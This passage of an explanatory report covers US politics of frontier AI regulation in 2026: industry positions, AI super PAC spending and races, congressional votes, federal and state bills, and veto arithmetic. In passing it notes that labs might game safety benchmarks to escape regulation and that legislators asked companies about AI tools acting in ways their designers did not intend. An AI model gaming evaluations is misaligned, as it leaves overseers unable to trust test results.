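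David Sacks defended the directive on 13 June, but two weeks later, after the request to OpenAI, he wrote on X that Trump had set out to win a global race by being "pro-innovation", and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". In May he had similarly feared that voluntary vetting would turn into licensing.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers that summer about the most powerful open-weight models. Amodei argues that a developer can't withdraw access or repair the safeguards once the weights are public. OpenAI, which has published its own open model, said that openness was part of "democratizing access" but belonged within a national framework. It didn't explain how that would work. It also warned about rivals copying models through distillation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in Biden's White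 House, replied that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted rules for frontier models but disagreed over how strict they should be. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a frontier safety bill with compulsory independent testing and penalties. Some weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without them, which would cost leading labs less.

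By September the appeals had spread across the industry. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report of 15 September, described technology companies' increasingly urgent warnings meeting "political intransigence in Washington". Two weeks later six AI companies signed Trump's accord, which left them to police themselves. A company that wanted a law could still sign, since the accord was what the administration was offering. But signing let the administration say that the industry had agreed to a safety policy, which made a law look less urgent.

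The positions of the other large firms are easier to infer from their actions than from their requests. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia attended the August briefing on the framework, which gave them an early look at the rules and kept them on good terms with officials. Their attendance doesn't show whether they would support a compulsory version. Meta and the founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz also put large sums into elections, which is better evidence of their aims.

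### The contrast with Biden's reporting duty

The industry was less willing to accept mandatory rules in 2023. That July, seven large AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, promised Biden's White House that they would test their models before release. Biden's order then required companies to report test results. Industry critics joined Republicans in calling this an overreach, according to a later Axios report, although the requirement could not delay a release.

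Three years later a far harsher measure took two products off the market, and many executives responded by asking for clearer regulation. More dangerous models may have changed some minds, but the alternative to regulation had also become worse for companies. In 2023 the alternative to Biden's duty was no obligation at all, but by June 2026 the alternative to a law was a letter that could arrive without warning. Some of the demand for regulation may fade if a later president stops sending such letters.

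### Did safety advocates bring this on themselves?

Some critics blamed Anthropic for the shutdown of its own models. Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, wrote on Facebook that Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" had caused it and that "one reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", though he also called the directive a significant escalation in the politicization of AI. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), Jon Decker, who directs the advocacy group American Commitment, accused Anthropic of begging for intervention out of self-interest. He quoted a Trump administration official who had told Politico that a company can't say its product might destroy the world "and then not expect the government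 to be involved".

Decker is probably partly right, since officials who had heard for years that frontier models were dangerous needed less persuading when Amazon reported a bypass. But the known trigger was that report, and the White House also held back a model made by OpenAI, whose president was funding a campaign for light regulation. Decker's article treats both cases as export controls, but OpenAI received only a request, so his claim that Anthropic's lobbying brought formal controls on the whole industry goes too far.

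Decker also accused Amodei of wanting "rules for thee, but not for me". The fairness of that charge depends on how closely the directive resembled what Amodei had proposed. His plan called for independent assessors, named categories of risk and a finding of unacceptable danger before the government could block a model. Lutnick's letter came with no published standard and no outside assessment, so someone could support Amodei's plan and still object to the directive without being inconsistent.

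That reply answers the charge of hypocrisy better than the worry about power. Under Amodei's plan, the government would still decide what counts as unacceptable, and a president who disliked a company could pressure the assessors or the agency. Companies could also exploit fixed standards. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, told Axios that labs might "game" the benchmarks to escape regulation. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that release was the right time for a check, because commercial pressure would rush any test done then. She suggested regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. This would spare developers a sudden shutdown on launch day and would cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

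The other accusation is that Anthropic wants rules in order to shut out competitors. Sacks has called this regulatory capture, meaning that leading firms shape regulation to suit themselves. The accusation is most plausible for open-weight models, where both closed-model labs are asking for scrutiny of products that undercut theirs. It is weaker for mandatory testing of frontier models backed by fines, which would apply first to Anthropic and a handful of companies of similar size. Small firms could still suffer if the testing threshold dropped over time.

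OpenAI has also been suspected of self-interest. In April, critics in a Fortune (2026) article thought its policy proposals were cover for having no regulation at all. A former Senate staff member quoted in the article said the ideas were "not wrong" but that OpenAI had not supplied real mechanisms to carry them out. Opponents of regulation have interests too, since Andreessen Horowitz profits if the companies it owns face fewer rules. A firm's self-interest is a good reason to check the details of its proposal, such as where it sets a threshold and who does the testing, but it can't show that the proposal is bad policy. Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry".

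### Two networks and their donors

Most of the industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. They must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The count comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

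Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws (preemption). Fortune (2025) reported at the network's launch in August 2025 that it would follow Sacks's approach and support friendly candidates in both parties. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. These four donors gave more than 90% of the money that the network's super PACs reported raising, based on figures in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's tracker.

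Public First, which has asked for stronger safeguards, began as a response to Leading the Future. Its super PACs disclosed about $3.2 million from Anthropic employees, including $1 million from Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Much of the rest came from a parent nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Public First and Leading the Future each have one committee for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans.

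| | Leading the Future, after the election | Public First, to late October |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| For Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| For Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Against Democrats | $8.2 million | None |
| Against Republicans | None | $0.8 million |

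Public First's committees spent about $10 million more than the tracker shows them receiving, so the tracker probably omits some transfers. One candidate, Alex Bores of New York, skews the network's party split toward Democrats. He accounted for $13.2 million of its spending, and without him it had spent $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. Leading the Future also spent more supporting Republicans than Democrats. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, and both networks needed allies in the majority.

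The groups have announced larger totals than their filings show. Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It had earlier announced $125 million by the end of 2025, but its FEC filing for that year showed $50.3 million, NOTUS reported. Pledges may explain part of the gap, and so may money held by its nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that The Intercept found the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleged this broke disclosure rules.

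Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so the public could trace about a quarter of the total. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. It barred the group from using either gift to influence an election, but this restriction has limited effect because spending Anthropic's money on educational work frees the group's other money for campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised the arrangement because super PACs otherwise have to name their funders. The criticism has some force because the group itself campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

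OpenAI formally distances itself from its president's donations. It said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. Opinion inside the labs is more divided than the large donations suggest. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google had contributed to his group. Anthropic employees who gave to individual campaigns gave mainly to Democrats such as Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, according to records compiled by Transformer, though the network these employees support also backs Republicans.

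Meta concentrated on the states. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes four super PACs, including Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. Meta began by supporting Republicans in Texas, where it is building three data centres, and by entering at least four state legislative races in Illinois. Its $65 million is separate from the $79 million spent on Congress. The money is better evidence of concern about state laws than about federal review of Meta's models, because a company worried mainly about federal review would have little reason to spend so much on state legislators.

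The same caution applies to the two national networks. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both accept some safeguards and differ most over preemption. They partly agree even on that, since Carson said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. A donor could support either network without a firm view on whether the Commerce Department should be able to stop a release.

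### Three races

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him. CNBC reported that the group supported the final law but opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version. Public First spent $13.2 million for him by the tracker's count, or about $15 million by Sataua's. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

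In South Carolina, Leading the Future's committees spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. The network had formed one of these committees, Building the Future, late in the campaign to support candidates who favoured data centres. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) noted that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. The money tied Graham to data centres, an unpopular local issue that has little to do with who may use a frontier model.

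The race in Florida's 25th district shows how poorly the two networks fit party lines. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent about $260,000 for the incumbent, Jared Moskowitz. Public First's Republican committee spent $857,000 for his challenger, Scott Singer, and another $740,000 against Daniel Franzese, also a Republican. So the network that wanted stronger safeguards was trying to replace a Democrat with a Republican. Moskowitz won by five points.

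### Win rates and influence

Both networks did very well in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to CNBC. Public First had won ten of its eleven races, losing only the one in which it backed Bores. Both networks did much worse in competitive November contests, according to figures from Sataua, the tracker and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

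| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $5.2 million for Graham (R) | — | Andrews (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | — | $0.3 million for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |
| Florida 25th | $0.3 million for Moskowitz (D) | $0.9 million for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Montana 1st | $0.6 million for Flint (R) | — | Forstag (D), after Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | $0.5 million for Buckhout (R), in the primary | — | Davis (D) |
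| Colorado 8th | — | $0.6 million against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | — | $1.0 million for Marques (R), in the primary | Figures (D) |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races in the table, and Public First's won two of its four. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported, but two Republicans it backed also lost. Democrats took both houses of Congress that night, and prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption were also major issues in the campaign, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Republicans backed by AI money would probably have struggled even without that backing.

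A network can raise its win rate by choosing safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future also preferred safe seats in the autumn. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Sledge interprets this as a retreat after the industry discovered how unpopular it was. Backing safe seats also makes sense for a donor who wants a hearing from people certain to be in Congress next year.

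Even a win in a close race doesn't show that voters endorsed a position on AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an advertisement that Leading the Future's Republican committee ran for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and didn't mention AI, though it did refer to technology investment that would help "defeat China". Gober won his primary, but the advertisement gave voters almost no information about what its sponsors wanted.

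Spending on a losing campaign can still buy influence if it frightens other politicians. Before the New York primary, White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would hardly change federal policy. But she said the spending sent a message to every other candidate considering taking a side on regulation. Win rates don't count legislators who quietly drop a bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was. Congress passed a major cryptocurrency law after Fairshake's 2024 campaign, which offers some support for the idea, though a friendly president and majority would have helped in any case.

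The threat of campaign spending works only while politicians believe it, and the November election results weakened it. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left, enough to pay for two more campaigns like the one against Bores. Members of the new Congress will know that when they vote on AI bills. Comparing the votes of members who received AI money with those of similar members who didn't would measure its influence better than the election results do.

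## Votes and bills in Congress and the states

Congress has recorded few votes on AI, and the main ones concern related questions, such as whether states may regulate it and whether export controls apply to chips that foreigners use over the internet. Several members have drafted bills on federal testing of frontier models. House leaders had brought none of these bills to the floor by mid-September 2026, when the House was about to leave for the midterm elections.

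### What a roll call can and can't show

A recorded vote is stronger evidence of a member's position than a statement because the member has to accept or reject a particular text, usually on a day someone else chose. Opponents can cite the vote for years. Mike Rounds could tell a reporter in June that he would withhold judgment on the Commerce directive, but a roll call would have listed him as for, against or absent. A roll call also covers the whole chamber, including the many members no reporter asked.

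However, party leaders decide which bills get a vote, and they rarely schedule one that would split their own party. A party can therefore be badly divided over a subject even if its voting record shows no split. House members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a petition, but members of the majority seldom defy their leaders in this way.

In 2026 the House majority used its control of the agenda to keep AI regulation off the floor. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Solender reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. The House did pass a measure that week to curb the costs of AI data centres, which Santaliz (2026), in *House votes to curb AI data center costs*, described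 as a response to a pre-election flashpoint. Leaders had time for an AI vote that suited their candidates, so the lack of a vote on testing reflects their choice and is weak evidence of how members would have voted.

| Date | Question | Result | Republicans | Democrats and allied independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Senate Commerce Committee: repeal Biden's AI order | Failed, 12–14 | For | Against |
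| 1 July 2025 | Senate: remove the ten-year bar on state AI laws | Passed, 99–1 | 52–1 | 47–0 |
| 12 January 2026 | House: extend export controls to remote access | Passed, 369–22 | 167–22 | 202–0 |

Ted Cruz forced the committee vote while Biden was president. It split exactly by party, and it was the only one of the three votes about federal oversight of AI developers. The other two votes, both lopsided, concerned the rights of states and competition with China.

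### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. The House passed its version of the bill in May by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later said that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. A vote for a large bill therefore does not necessarily show support for each of its parts.

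The Senate did vote on the moratorium separately. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected that it would undermine state laws protecting children online and consumers' privacy. She then agreed with Cruz on a shorter, five-year version that exempted some state laws. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that the deal collapsed during the long series of votes on amendments. Blackburn, her fellow Republican Susan Collins and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey then moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate agreed 99–1, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, published by Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee.

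The margin overstates how far senators agreed. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. The Washington Times (2025) reported that even Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes a report in The Hill in which he acknowledged that many senators would rather have avoided the question. Once the compromise failed, senators who favoured a moratorium gained nothing by voting for it.

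The senators did not reject preemption in general. Blackburn said that states should keep their powers until Congress passed federal laws to replace theirs, and she named online child safety and privacy as subjects for those laws. A senator who agreed with her could still vote later for a federal AI law that overrode the states.

### Export controls and chips

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote use. Its supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting powerful American chips through cloud services. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51–0 in April 2025, according to Open States, a legislative tracker.

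All the floor votes against the bill came from Republicans, as the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026) shows. Still, 88% of the Republicans who voted supported it. Leaders had brought the bill up under a procedure that limits debate and requires two thirds of those voting. They normally reserve this procedure for bills they expect to pass easily. The Congressional Record lists another 39 members as not voting.

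The vote became relevant to AI releases five months later, when the Commerce directive relied on treating foreigners' use of Fable 5 as an export. Most of the House had voted to give the department more power over remote access, but that bill was aimed at foreign customers, and the directive led Anthropic to cut off Americans as well. The roll call is good evidence that both parties accept export controls on AI hardware, but weak evidence of whether they would support stopping an American company's release.

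Congress also makes some decisions on AI without recording who supported them. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act, by the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, to its annual defence bill. The measure would have made chip manufacturers serve American customers before foreign ones. Senators approved it by voice vote in a package of 48 amendments and then passed the defence bill 77–20, Roll Call (2025) reported. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) reported that Microsoft supported the measure and Nvidia opposed it. The House version of the defence bill lacked the measure, and negotiators left it out of the final text.

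China hawks tried the same route in July 2026. Three more bills on chips and chipmaking equipment were likely to enter the Senate's next defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Jim Banks's office. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three with support from both parties.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

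After the 99–1 vote, House Republican leaders tried again to override state AI laws, this time through the defence bill in late 2025, but failed despite Trump's support. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and the president's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. States with laws on the list could lose some federal grants, including broadband money.

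A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Only Congress, or an agency regulation that Congress has authorised, can preempt a state law, and a lawsuit against one succeeds only if a court finds that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a frontier AI law later the same month.

The administration had more success with bills that states had not yet passed. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer quoted in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026), said the administration had helped kill bills in Republican-controlled Utah and Florida. Its pressure on states probably depends more on Trump's influence over Republican legislators than on the text of the order. A successor could revoke the order in a day, but that would not revive bills legislators had already dropped. Stauss wondered whether the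 administration would have the same power over states in 2027.

The order left preemption to Congress. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan offered a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, wrote that the draft would also put existing federal programmes into law. States would give up some power for a limited time in return for a federal framework. This exchange was closer to what Blackburn had asked for than Cruz's moratorium had been.

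Trahan's own party led the opposition. The House Democrats' commission on AI said on the day of release that it could not support the draft because the text "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the draft's preemption clause, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The Republican House majority leader, Steve Scalise, supported preemption but wanted the Energy and Commerce Committee to write the bill instead of Obernolte.

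### The main federal bills

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, drawn from the June draft. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, wrote that it would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. An audit of a company's safety procedures can reveal a serious problem, but it differs from a government review that a model must pass before public release.

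After the midterms, Trahan went further. Her deputy chief of staff said she would push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for a separate measure making clear that companies can be liable when AI systems act in harmful ways (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). These plans shift attention from the company's procedures to the model itself. With Democrats about to take over the committees, Trahan also had less need to write a bill that Republican chairmen would accept.

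The bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is more forceful. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers of the largest models to take part. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The ban would also apply to developers that withheld information from the programme. But the bill does not require models to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release one that performed badly. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might include a licensing system.

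Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who helped lead the opposition to the June draft, has a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, so it comes closest of the four proposals in the table to writing the government's June 2026 intervention into law.

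| | Hawley–Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act | Trahan's plan for 2027 | Lieu–Moran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Energy Department | Outside auditors examine developers | Independent experts test models | — |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, if the developer refuses to take part | — | — | Homeland Security could order a shutdown |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | — | Clearer liability for harm | — |
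| State law | Not overridden | The June draft would have overridden it for three years | — | — |
| Sponsors | Republican and Democrat | Republican and Democrat | Democrat | Democrat and Republican |

A dash means that public accounts of the proposal mention no such provision.

Three of the four proposals have sponsors from both parties, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. A member can join a bill without persuading any colleague, and a year after Hawley introduced his bill, his Republican leaders had not given it a vote. The sponsors of the bipartisan bills also disagree about which department should be responsible, with Hawley and Blumenthal favoring Energy and Trahan favoring Commerce.

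Bernie Sanders announced in June that he would draft a bill giving the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, with seats on their boards. He wrote that the government could then "block decisions that hurt our citizens", which would presumably include releasing a dangerous model. Trump said the same week that he would meet companies to discuss federal stakes, so this idea did not divide the parties neatly either.

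A modest bill by Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding may matter more for what outlasts Trump. The House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Commerce Department set up CAISI and could close it. If the bill passed, a president would need Congress to agree to abolish the centre, although he could still neglect it. The bill would not require developers to submit their models.

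Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the first days of January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The same applies to the Remote Access Security Act, even though it received 369 votes in the House.

### State laws on frontier models

California was the first state to try to regulate the release of frontier models. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it singled out the most expensive models even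 though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing employees who raise concerns. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. Wiener had given up the strongest part of SB 1047, and the new law does not let California stop a release.

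New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to the California law.

Democrats held large majorities in both legislatures, so Republican votes could not have blocked any of these bills. The decisive resistance came from Democratic governors. Two Democratic states have considered banning the release of dangerous models and then settled for transparency requirements, which is a reason to doubt that Democrats in Washington would pass a stronger law simply because they had the votes. The governors were also weighing the possibility that companies would leave their states, which Congress need not consider because leaving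 the country is much harder.

The Massachusetts frontier safety bill raised a similar question in 2026 about whether telling the public about risks was enough or someone outside the company should check them. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed different versions of the bill.

Stauss told Bracy that several Republican states had also passed AI laws in the past two years, though Democratic states' laws were more far-reaching. November's elections may lead to more state AI laws. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Iowa.

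### How legislators treated AI before the parties took sides

The best evidence on how AI becomes a party issue also comes from state legislatures. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislators and studied laws enacted between 2019 and 2022, before most voters had used a chatbot. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. For the case studies, they read testimony and debates and examined committee and floor votes.

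Legislators from the two parties largely agreed that there was a problem. About 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. But they disagreed about the remedy, with 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans favouring formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less supportive of building up the government's own expertise in AI, which a testing centre like CAISI requires.

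Among particular uses of AI, the researchers reported the largest gap between the parties on autonomous weapons, where 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Four years later, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the same subject. Their dispute therefore followed an existing party divide, unlike the response to a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so their percentages have a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, even if those who replied were typical. Chance could easily explain the six-point difference on social and ethical risks, but the gap on weapons is too large for that.

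The case studies show how the same legislators could unite over one AI bill and divide over the next.

| State and year | What the law did | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to the public the tools that assess defendants' risk before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants when AI analysed their video interviews, and get their consent | Support from both parties |
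| Illinois, 2021 | Made some employers report the race of applicants and of people they hired | A small block of Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing for discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Democrats with some Republicans |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can set off a party split. One is how the problem is defined. Idaho's bill originally required proof that the tools were free of racial bias, and it barely got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped that requirement and argued for transparency alone, and the amended bill passed unanimously.

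The second trigger is the policy tool. Illinois Republicans readily accepted a requirement to notify job applicants, but some opposed a requirement to send data to the state, even though it included no means of enforcement.

The third factor is who takes part. Ten insurance associations testified against Colorado's insurance bill or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics appeared. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill a year later, while the companies that made the technology had few allies. Businesses don't always oppose such bills. A trade group for bail insurers helped write Idaho's bill because tools that let more defendants go home without paying bail threatened its members' income.

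The last trigger is the established policy field to which legislators attach the issue. The researchers call deliberately choosing a favourable field "subsystem shopping". Colorado's sponsors covered both schools and police in one bill, which kept it from becoming another fight over criminal justice.

Members of Congress have to decide whether model testing belongs with the NSA, the Commerce Department or the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The decision is partly about which agency has the right staff, but it also affects whether Republicans see the bill as national defence or as business regulation.

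The researchers warn that agreement on light measures may be a "pseudo-consensus". A Republican may accept a disclosure rule hoping to avoid anything stronger, while a Democrat may vote for it as a first step. Support for the FRONTIER Act's audits would therefore be a poor predictor of support for a power to block releases. The study looked only at bills that passed and at uses such as hiring and policing, so it is a limited guide to 2026. But its account of policy tools fits what happened to SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, except that Democratic governors resisted the stronger tool in those cases.

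### The vote arithmetic of the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. By 4 December they had 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, the largest majority for either party since the 1990 elections (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). The 260th seat came from a Minnesota recount reported the same day (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Minnesota was still due to certify its result on 8 December, and two Louisiana seats depended on runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

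Democrats and the independents who sit with them will hold 56 Senate seats. Alaska, which gave them the 56th, certified its result on 23 November, but candidates had until 3 December to contest it in court (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*).

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 to 262 | None | — |
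| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 | 16–17% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

The override figures assume that no Democrat defects and that every member votes. Attendance matters because the Constitution requires two thirds of those voting. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, counted 259 Democratic House seats, so he put the number of House Republicans needed for an override at 31. By either his count or the one used here, an override is harder to win in the Senate.

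At least four Republican senators have spoken in favour of some federal oversight of AI: Hawley, Todd Young, John Curtis and John Thune. But they have not backed the same bill, and Thune wants light regulation. Overriding a veto would take seven more Republicans. Sarah Binder, a scholar of Congress at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that those seven may be easier to win than they seem. Few senators sit near the ideological centre, she said, so a bill that Democrats had weakened enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more.

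Such a bill could also lose Democrats. Preemption is the obvious concession to offer Republicans, but the Democratic commission rejected it in June even when it was limited to three years. Democratic leaders could lose 42 of their 260 House members and still pass a bill, but to override a veto they would need another Republican vote for each Democrat they lost. The party is divided over how far regulation should go. Sanders and Greg Casar want to curb superintelligence, while Scott Peters, a moderate California Democrat, told Politico that the discussion so far had been "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact".

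The Remote Access Security Act passed the House with far more Republican votes than a veto override would require. But the bill restricted foreigners, and Republicans did not have to defy a veto to support it. Voting to limit Trump's control over American AI companies would be much harder for them.

Democrats could also put AI rules into a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the defence bill, which a president is more reluctant to veto. The Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel agency regulations by simple majority, would help them less. Stevenson notes that it doesn't apply directly to presidential actions, so it couldn't be used to cancel the review order, and Trump could veto any resolution passed under it.

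Congress can use some of its powers without Republican votes or Trump's signature. The Senate can refuse to confirm his nominees, including those who would run the agencies that review models, and committee chairs can issue subpoenas. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which Scalise wanted to handle AI legislation, and Zoe Lofgren of California is seeking the chair of the Science Committee. In October Lofgren and other senior Democrats wrote to five AI companies asking about their security practices and about AI tools that had acted in ways their designers did not intend. From January, Democratic chairs will be able to subpoena such answers and the review framework that the White House has refused to publish.

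## What opinion surveys and experiments show about party lines

Large majorities of Republicans and Democrats told pollsters in 2026 that they wanted the government to check powerful AI models. The next president could still drop the policy without losing much support, because a voter can support review, distrust the officials who carry it out, and vote based on grocery prices. Pollsters measure these attitudes with different questions, and the gap between the parties varies widely from one question to the next.

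### Support for review in principle

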